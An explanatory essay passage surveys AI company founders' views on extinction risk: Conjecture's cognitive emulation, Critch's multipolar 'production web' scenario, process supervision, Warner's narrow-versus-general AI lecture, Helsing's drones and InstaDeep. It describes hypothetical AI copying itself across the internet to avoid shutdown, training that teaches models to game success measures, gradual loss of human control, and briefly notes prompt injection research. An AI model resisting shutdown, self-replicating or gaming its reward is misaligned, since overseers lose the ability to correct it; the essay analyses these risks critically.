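The components have to be very reliable. If each one is right 99 per cent of the time, a chain of ten succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, and a chain of a hundred about 37 per cent. Leahy wrote that Conjecture's components would work with perfect accuracy, so that a system that could do a task once could repeat it any number of times. He conceded that such a system might write worse poetry than GPT-4. He offered no measurements to support his claim about accuracy.

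Conjecture hoped to have strong but limited systems before anyone deployed AGI, and to use them to speed up the research needed for real alignment. It never presented the plan as a full solution. A careless or malicious user could still cause a disaster, and Leahy has warned that somebody might remove a system's limits or run it in an open-ended loop.

The proposal drew a mixed response on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. In the comments on *Cognitive Emulation*, one reader called it a wish rather than a research agenda, since Conjecture was withholding the technical details for fear of helping others race ahead. Another noted that it resembled earlier approaches to AI, which had worked much less well than deep learning. A third pointed out that human-like systems might run very fast and in many copies, so a group of them could be far more capable than any group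 of people. Others liked that the plan was so different from everyone else's, since nobody knew how to solve the problem.

The objection about competition was probably the most serious. Conjecture itself expected its route to AGI to be slower. In *Our Story*, it compared itself to the Wright brothers, who learned to control a glider before they worried about an engine. But the Wrights' rivals had no working aeroplanes, whereas Conjecture's rivals already had products that millions of people used, and could keep improving them while Conjecture worked on control.

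### Why Conjecture closed

In February 2024 Leahy was optimistic about Conjecture, which had grown from 7 people to 20 and had its first business customers. He thought companies wanted exactly what cognitive emulation offered, software that follows instructions. Conjecture built a product called *Tactics* on this idea, and promised on the product's page that customers could review every step of an automated process.

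He was much more pessimistic about the wider world. In October 2024 he, Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi published *The Compendium*, a long introduction to extinction risk for non-technical readers. They argue that researchers grow modern AI systems from data without understanding the result, that AI able to do AI research would soon lead to superintelligence, and that nobody knows how to control it. They blame the AI race on the people and companies who have chosen to take part in it, and ask readers to take political action. Two months later, Leahy and Alfour (2024) wrote in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* that on its present path AI was far more likely to flood the world with low-quality content, weaken cybersecurity and "blow ourselves up" than to deliver its benefits.

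Conjecture changed its product in 2025, and in March 2026 Leahy announced in *Conjecture: A Retrospective* that the project was ending. *Lessons from Connor Leahy* links the change to limited funding and commercial competition. If that is right, Conjecture stopped pursuing cognitive emulation because of these pressures, much as its critics on LessWrong had predicted, rather than because the approach had failed a decisive technical test. Leahy also wrote that technology had advanced faster than the institutions that ought to govern it, and that he would now work on policy.

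In 2023 Leahy told members of the House of Lords that developers should be liable for harm their systems cause, that governments should cap the computing power used to train a model, and that there should be a tested way to halt dangerous deployments. He also spoke at the first AI Safety Summit that November. He is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he previously advised. ControlAI wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence, according to its home page, *Superintelligent AI*. Leahy wants an international ban that governments monitor through data centres and the supply of chips. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the first American bill that would impose such a ban, though it has not become law.

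Leahy's change of career fits his own theory. A safe design helps only if the most capable developers use it, and a small company in London couldn't make them do so. A ban would apply to every developer, but competing governments would have to agree to it.

### Andrew Critch and the many-systems route to extinction

Critch is a mathematician who previously worked as a stock trader and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, according to his LessWrong profile. In March 2021, before founding Encultured AI, he published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, about how humanity could die out without any single person, company or AI system causing it.

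A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to continue no matter who carries out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave.

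He then imagines an economy that works the same way:

- Software companies start selling an AI assistant for managers. It turns out to be able to do most of a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind.
- The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with each other. They include mines, builders, utilities and factories that can make almost anything, so this network, which he calls the "production web", needs less and less from outside.
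- Software and robots replace nearly all the firms' workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to persuade a court that the firms are doing harm.
- The firms adopt digital currencies because banks are too slow for them. Regulators can no longer follow what they are doing, and even their boards can't tell whether they still serve people.
- People eventually realize that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. Industry gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

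In a second version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the stricter ones give in. Every version ends the same way because the competition to produce more is the same. Critch concludes that fixing or closing one company wouldn't be enough, and that governments and firms would also have to reduce the competitive pressure and cooperate more with each other.

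The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a firm whose AI was really aligned would be just as automated and efficient as the others. He asked where such a firm would use its resources against its own shareholders' interests. This is a good objection to the story as Critch wrote it. Critch describes the firms' objectives as misaligned with human survival, so his story doesn't show that aligned systems could lead to extinction.

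A different example makes Critch's case better. Suppose 1,000 people each own a firm with a perfectly obedient AI. A new factory earns its owner $1 million and does $5 million of environmental damage, spread equally over all 1,000 owners. Each owner bears only $5,000 of the damage from their own factory, so each AI correctly advises building. If every owner builds one, each gains $1 million but suffers $5 million in damage, so they all end up $4 million worse off even though every AI served its owner.

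Christiano's side answers that the owners would all prefer an agreement not to build, and that capable AI could help them negotiate and enforce one. Much therefore depends on whether agreements can keep up with competition and whether they protect people who own no firms and have nothing to bargain with.

Critch's argument also exposes a gap in Leahy's plan. Cognitive emulation was supposed to make AI do exactly what its user asks. That would not help if the trouble comes from what competing users ask for. One of the LessWrong commenters made this point about Conjecture, writing that more human-like minds would leave the same economic and political forces in place. Leahy denies that competition excuses anyone, because people who build AI can choose to stop. Critch could accept that and still expect someone else to replace those who do.

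Critch developed the idea further in *TASRA* (2023), written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and published within weeks of the Statement. They sort large-scale harms from AI by a series of questions, beginning with whether any identifiable group is mainly accountable for the technology. If none is, they call the problem diffusion of responsibility. They criticise a 2015 classification by Yampolskiy for assuming that the makers of an AI system share a single intention.

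### Encultured AI and the turn to health care

Critch and Nick Hay announced Encultured AI in August 2022. They planned an online video game in which AI systems would interact with many human players. Other developers could use it to test whether their systems cooperated with people and respected human values. A game suited Critch's theory because he worried about what happens among many models and users, while most safety tests involve one of each. It would also have let a system fail without hurting anybody. But a system might behave well in a game and differently when real money or power is at stake.

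The company later moved into health care. In an October 2024 essay, *My Motivation and Theory of Change for Working in AI Healthtech*, Critch said he worried about "industrial dehumanization", in which AI gradually replaces people throughout the economy until industry no longer needs or looks after them. He hoped that a strong, AI-driven health industry, whose purpose is to keep people alive and well, would give part of the future economy a lasting reason to care for humans.

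This follows naturally from the production web, where the fatal step is that industry stops depending on people. But a company can automate a hospital as thoroughly as a factory. A flourishing health industry would at best be a powerful interest group on humanity's side, and it wouldn't stop other industries from using up the water.

### Andreas Stuhlmüller and the supervision of reasoning steps

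Conjecture named Ought, Stuhlmüller's nonprofit, among the organisations that had proposed ideas similar to cognitive emulation. Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun set out Ought's case in April 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Instead of training an AI by rewarding good final results, developers can break the work into steps that people understand and supervise each step.

Suppose someone asks an AI how much a drug lowers blood pressure. It finds a trial in which pressure fell by 12 points among patients on the drug, and answers "12 points". A supervisor who sees only the answer and the trial's headline figure may well approve it. If the AI has to show its steps, the supervisor can see that it never looked at the patients who took a placebo. Their pressure fell by 9 points, so the drug accounts for only 3 of the 12.

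The error matters more if approval is part of the training, because rewarding answers that look right teaches a system to produce convincing answers, whether or not they are true. A later trial may reveal a mistake about a blood pressure drug, but when a policy's effects take 30 years to appear, there is no result to check in time. Stuhlmüller and Byun feared that a very capable system trained on results would learn to manipulate the measure of success, which would be catastrophic if people had put it in charge of something important.

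There is some evidence that supervising steps improves accuracy. Ought's researchers reported in 2023 that breaking up the task raised the share of correct descriptions of the placebo in medical trials from 25 to 65 per cent. In the same year, OpenAI researchers trained one model to judge each step of a mathematical solution and another to judge only the final answer. When each model had to pick the best of many attempts, the first picked a correct solution for 78 per cent of the problems and the second for 72 per cent. Neither result shows that the method would keep a much more capable system safe. The steps a model writes down may not be the ones that determined its answer, and people can only supervise steps that they understand. Checking final answers automatically also takes fewer resources, and labs have since relied heavily on this to train models to reason.

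Elicit, the research assistant that grew out of this work, searches for papers, extracts details such as the number of participants, and puts them in a table. Users can check each entry against the passage it came from, which preserves part of Ought's original idea. Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation in September 2023, with $9 million from investors, and raised another $22 million in February 2025. Stuhlmüller remained its chief executive. The company's stated mission is to scale up good reasoning, which he and Byun regard as a contribution to safety because better reasoning should help people make decisions about AI. It markets itself mostly on fast and accurate literature reviews. Building a useful product for scientists is a much smaller achievement than changing how the frontier labs train their models.

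### Ryota Kanai and Araya

Kanai studied the brain at University College London and the University of Sussex before founding Araya in Tokyo in 2013. The company sells AI to industry, including image recognition and equipment control, and researches neuroscience and machine consciousness. Since 2020 he has also managed a project that aims to let people operate devices and communicate through brain-machine interfaces, as part of the Japanese government's Moonshot research programme.

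Kanai has proposed that consciousness depends on the brain's ability to generate internal versions of events, as when someone imagines a scene. In a 2017 essay for the magazine Nautilus, *We Need Conscious Robots*, he argued that a machine able to examine its own thinking could explain its decisions to people. Such explanations would serve much the same purpose as Stuhlmüller's visible steps, but they might be wrong, since people often give sincere but mistaken reasons for what they do. Kanai's enthusiasm for conscious machines sets him apart from Suleyman, who wants developers to avoid building AI that even seems conscious.

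Kanai has contributed to alignment most clearly as an organiser. In March 2023, two months before the Statement, Araya and Conjecture hosted the first Japan AI Alignment Conference in Tokyo, which brought Japanese researchers together with alignment specialists from abroad. He later became a director of the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese nonprofit that supports alignment research.

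## What have the founders who sell AI to governments, armed forces and industry said?

Marc Warner, Torsten Reil and Karim Beguir built their companies mostly on narrow AI, which is made for particular jobs such as forecasting hospital demand, guiding drones or planning train journeys. Warner has argued that governments should treat such systems quite differently from AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Reil's and Beguir's companies are a good test of his argument because narrow systems can also be dangerous.

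### Marc Warner on narrow AI and AGI

Warner co-founded Faculty in London in 2014 and sat on the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the British government. In June 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety published the Statement, he said governments might eventually have to ban some AGI systems, possibly by prohibiting algorithms above a certain complexity or amount of computing power, according to the BBC's *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns*. Before any ban, he wanted strong limits on computing power, transparency and audit requirements, and more safety technology inside the systems. He thought narrow AI could be regulated in the same way as existing technology.

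Warner's reason was that nobody could give a good scientific justification for why machines at least as smart as people should be safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developers, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, and he didn't say it was. He also rejected the complaint that worrying about AGI distracts from problems such as biased recruitment software. He said this was like being asked to choose between safe cars and safe aeroplanes, and that he wanted both.

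Warner (2023), in *Human-led AI*, a lecture he gave at Gresham College in London that November, set out the case for the distinction at length. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence varies in generality as well as capability. A chess computer can beat anyone at chess but can't tell a cat from a dog, so it is highly capable and very narrow. A person can pursue goals in far more settings.
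2. Superintelligence seems possible. No scientific theory makes the human brain the limit, and people who assumed that humans were special have often been wrong, as they were about the Earth's place in the universe.
3. A superintelligence would be a very powerful optimiser, like a chess computer whose board is the whole world. It wouldn't need to become evil to do harm.
4. Nobody knows how to write down a goal that includes everything people care about. Warner imagined telling a robot to fetch coffee as fast as possible. It smashed the door on its way, so he told it not to, and the next day it stepped on the cat. After several more corrections, it noticed that it was raining and came back without any coffee.
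5. A system with a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. An AI told to cut carbon in the atmosphere might copy itself across the internet, because people whose jobs depend on emissions would want to shut it down.
6. People have used many narrow systems for decades and can understand and control them. They can't yet do that with systems that are both very general and very capable. Developers should therefore move as fast as is reasonable with the first kind, which Warner called the green zone, and be cautious about the second, the red zone. He left open whether anyone should enter the red zone at all.

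The fourth step is the most outdated, because current chatbots can identify that someone who wants coffee doesn't want a dead cat. It is still uncertain whether a very capable system would act on that information, which is Leahy's worry too. The fifth step, like Leahy's argument, depends on the system pursuing a goal single-mindedly. Warner mentioned a possible remedy, which is to make a system permanently unsure of what people want, so that it asks before it acts.

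He was cautious about predicting how soon any of this might happen. He said the computing power used to train leading models had grown a millionfold in ten years, which is about fourfold a year. He found that the computing used for recent models was roughly similar to estimates of what a human brain does in its first 18 years, but warned that the estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

### Can governments regulate by that line?

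Most of the AI that people use today falls somewhere between a chess computer and a superintelligence, which makes it hard to draw a line between the two. Warner said in 2023 that developers were on a cusp between the two zones. The same general-purpose model can translate a contract and look for security flaws. Officials would regulate it lightly if they judged it by the translation, but strictly if they judged it by everything it could do.

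Warner's BBC interview suggests a way round this. Governments could limit the computing power used to train general-purpose models, and apply ordinary medical or financial rules to each product built with them. Officials can measure computing power much more easily than generality. But a fixed limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a model that needs ten times the limit today could be trained within it in less than four years.

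Warner was less definite about policy in the lecture than he had been in June. He sorted the possibilities into four cases by how soon superintelligence will arrive and how hard it will be to make it care about people. Those who answer "soon" and "hard" want to stop most research and move the rest to one international centre, which would concentrate control in a few hands and might drive some countries to run secret programmes. Those who answer "late" and "easy" want wide deployment, which would be disastrous if they were wrong. Warner wanted a mix of policies that would hold up reasonably well in any of the four cases.

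He was also wary of regulation, since Britain struggles to regulate even housing and energy well. He suggested borrowing clinical trials from medicine and open crash investigations from aviation, but noted that slow drug trials also lead to deaths. Faculty's *Human-led AI* (2024), a summary of the lecture, puts more weight on speed and says that "hypothetical concerns" about unknown technologies must not delay the use of safe ones. That is consistent with the lecture, but one would also expect a company that sells narrow AI to stress it.

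Faculty's own method, which Warner also calls human-led AI, requires that every algorithm has a mechanism governing its actions, that engineers can test each component separately, and that people can understand why the system acts as it does. The method resembles Conjecture's cognitive emulation but is much less ambitious. Faculty places its method in the green zone. Warner pointed to other researchers, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, for ways to make more general systems safe.

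### Faculty's customers and critics

Faculty builds AI systems for companies and public bodies, and helps them use other developers' models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its tools forecast demand for NHS services. In 2023 it described itself as OpenAI's only technical partner for helping customers put ChatGPT and similar products into their systems. In *G-Cloud 15 Applied AI* (2026), a brochure for public-sector buyers, Faculty reports more than 300 clients in over 20 countries and calls itself a safety partner to frontier labs.

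The British government has also paid Faculty for safety work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's contract notice, *AI Safety Research Services*, records a £487,325 award on 5 September 2023. Officials held no competition, writing that for technical reasons only Faculty could supply the service. The Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* reports that the company has also run tests for the government's AI Safety Institute since 2023 and has at least £26.6 million in government contracts.

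Critics first objected to Faculty's political connections. The company had worked for Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit, and Warner's brother Ben, who had worked at Faculty, became an adviser in Downing Street. The connection with OpenAI is a more specific problem, because the AI Safety Institute was set up to examine models from the frontier labs. A contractor that earns money from OpenAI's products may prefer not to find serious faults in them, though it may also gain from finding faults, since they create demand for more tests. These incentives do not mean that Faculty's tests were unsound, but they are a good reason for the government to have someone else check the results.

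In January 2025 the Guardian reported that Faculty was also developing AI for military drones, in a story that Rainbow Radio republished as *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025). Hadean, the startup working with Faculty, said the work included identifying subjects and tracking moving objects. When Sifted asked about the story, Andrew van der Lem, who works on defence at Faculty, said many people had treated it as an advert. His reply suggests that the story didn't hurt the company's business, but it doesn't address whether one company should both advise a government on AI safety and build its military systems.

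The consulting firm Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty in March 2026 for an undisclosed sum. Warner remained Faculty's chief executive and also became Accenture's chief technology officer (Accenture, 2026). He now helps set the technology strategy of a company with about 784,000 employees. In Accenture's announcement, he called the next few years "hugely consequential for the world", but he was talking about companies that need to adapt to AI.

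### Torsten Reil and Helsing

Reil ran a games and animation company before he co-founded Helsing in 2021 with Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler. Coulter (2026), in *Helsing raises $1.8bn backed by Goldman and Lightspeed*, reported that the Munich company began with battlefield software and then expanded quickly into hardware. Its products include:

- the HX-2, a small strike drone with a simple frame that takes about 45 minutes to assemble, before workers add the motors and electronics;
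- the CA-1 Europa, a pilotless jet 36 feet long, which SiliconANGLE's *Defense technology startup Helsing raises $1.8B at $18B valuation* (2026) describes as the company's flagship;
- Lura, software that identifies ships from underwater sound and runs on an unmanned glider;
- Clarity, a platform launched in November 2026 that organises battlefield information for an operator to review.

Helsing uses much of the same software across these machines. Köhler told journalists in July 2025 that the program running AI models on the Eurofighter jet also runs them on a small drone. At the same event, described in Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025), the company's head of air systems said that an AI pilot can train for a million flight hours in 72 hours. An experienced human pilot retires with about 5,000 flight hours.

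Helsing raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion in July 2026, making it Europe's best-funded defence technology startup, according to Reuters' *Europe's Helsing raises $1.8 billion, valuing defence group at $18 billion*. Bloomberg's *Helsing Co-CEO Reil Warns of Defense Tech Bubble in Europe* (2025) reported that Reil had warned in October 2025 that the industry was in a bubble and that about 80 per cent of Europe's defence startups probably wouldn't survive.

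Reil seems never to have explained publicly why he signed the Statement or said how likely he thinks extinction is. He talks instead about the danger from Russia. In 2025 he told journalists that Russia was making or refurbishing about 1,500 tanks a year and that Europe couldn't wait for governments to commission research.

Simon Brunjes, Helsing's head of land systems, gave the company's position that a person must approve every attack by its drones. If a drone loses contact, it abandons the attack and flies back to where it last had a connection, and a person must then decide again. He said Helsing could remove the person but had decided on moral grounds not to, partly because he had seen targets close to Ukrainian kindergartens. He added that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be a different question, because an enemy without such scruples might win.

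That exception matters because Helsing is preparing for such a war, in which it expects the German army to use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day. If each made one attack and an operator spent five minutes on each decision, 21 people working eight-hour shifts could approve them all. Two people could do it at 20 seconds per decision, but they would have little time to think. So the number of attacks doesn't by itself force an army to remove people. Speed and jamming are stronger reasons to do so, since an enemy who jams the connection can stop a drone that has to wait for approval.

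Helsing's customers may ask for weapons with more autonomy before any such war. Helsing already supplies the German armed forces. *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026), an investigation for the German newsroom Correctiv, found that the German government considers the use of weapons without human involvement possible in principle and is pressing in international talks for more leeway.

### Does military AI add to the risk of extinction?

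Many critics of military AI worry more about civilians and accountability than about extinction. Overton (2026), in *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control*, argues that these problems become more urgent as AI systems become harder to understand. Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026) describe a new arms race in *AI*, a report on the autonomous weapons industry that also covers Helsing. They note that critics say human review often lasted only a few seconds when the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to list targets in Gaza. HEIST also drew a comparison with Lavender in *Why Did an Arms Firm Just Unveil Its AI Targeting System* (2026), when Helsing launched Clarity in Berlin. Clarity's operators may be far more careful, but human review is a weak safeguard unless they have time to disagree with the software.

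Extinction would require more than these harms. A strike drone can't make long-term plans or copy itself to other computers, and its software is narrow by Warner's definition. But an army that puts thousands of weapons under software control creates something a more general AI could take over, which is close to Mostaque's scenario of a billion robots and a bad firmware upgrade. Rival armies might also stop requiring human approval because each fears the other already has. A fault could then widen a war between nuclear powers before anyone had time to intervene. Helsing also works with Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose models, so its systems may not stay narrow.

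In a 2025 discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Pre 10*, Benjamin Tallis of Helsing defended autonomy in weapons, arguing that armies already delegate limited tasks to subordinates and that autonomous weapons extend this practice to machines. The comparison is partly helpful, since a commander can restrict a drone to a certain area and kind of target. But a soldier can notice that a situation has changed, refuse an unlawful order and stand trial afterwards. At the same event, Austria's ambassador, Aloisia Wörgetter, called for legally binding international rules.

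More broadly, Scherf and Reil defend Helsing's work as deterrence. They argue that Europe has fewer soldiers and machines than Russia and needs better technology to keep Russia from attacking. If they are right, Helsing may prevent a war that would kill many people, and a European company that refused to build such weapons wouldn't stop Russia or China from building them. But Russian and Chinese leaders can reason the same way. Critch worries about this kind of competition, in which each side acts sensibly and everyone ends up in more danger. One can support arming Europe and still want a treaty that keeps people in control of attacks, and Brunjes's remarks suggest that Helsing would find its present rule easier to keep if its enemies had to follow it too.

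### Karim Beguir and InstaDeep

Beguir founded InstaDeep in Tunis in 2014 with Zohra Slim, and later moved its headquarters to London. The company specialises in decisions with too many possible answers to check them all. It has worked on train scheduling with the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, and its product DeepPCB works out where to run the connections on a circuit board. InstaDeep often uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries a plan, receives a score and learns to make plans that score better.

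The flaw in Warner's coffee robot could also appear in railway scheduling. A scheduler told to minimise minutes of delay might cancel a train with few passengers, because a cancelled train adds no minutes of delay. But a railway controller would soon notice and could correct the scoring rule. The flaw is much less serious in a system that controls only a timetable, which is a good argument for Warner's lighter treatment of narrow AI.

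InstaDeep and the German vaccine maker BioNTech built a system to identify dangerous coronavirus variants from their genetic sequences. The companies said in January 2022 that it had identified more than 90 per cent of the variants the World Health Organization later designated, on average two months early. InstaDeep also trained the Nucleotide Transformer, a family of models that learn patterns in DNA. These narrow systems could save many lives by giving vaccine makers more time. But knowing which mutations help a virus escape immunity could also help someone who wanted to cause a pandemic, the danger that Suleyman emphasises. Rules based only on how general a system is would miss this danger, so governments also need to consider what a narrow system is for and who can use it.

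In January 2023, BioNTech agreed to buy InstaDeep for about £362 million, plus up to £200 million if InstaDeep met certain targets. It completed the purchase that July, and Beguir stayed on as InstaDeep's chief executive. His signature doesn't show when he expects AGI or how he thinks it might go wrong.

### The lesser-known founders

In September 2022, before he signed the Statement, Jonathan Cefalu and colleagues at Preamble published a paper on how hostile text can make a language model ignore its instructions, an attack now known as prompt injection.

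Cefalu and Michael Andregg of Fathom Radiant both signed the pause letter. Andregg's position is a little awkward because faster optical hardware could make it cheaper to train the models that the signatories wanted to halt.

The Center for AI Safety gives only a name, a job title and a company for Jack Kokko, Anant Bhardwaj, Younghyun Chung and Peter Griggs.
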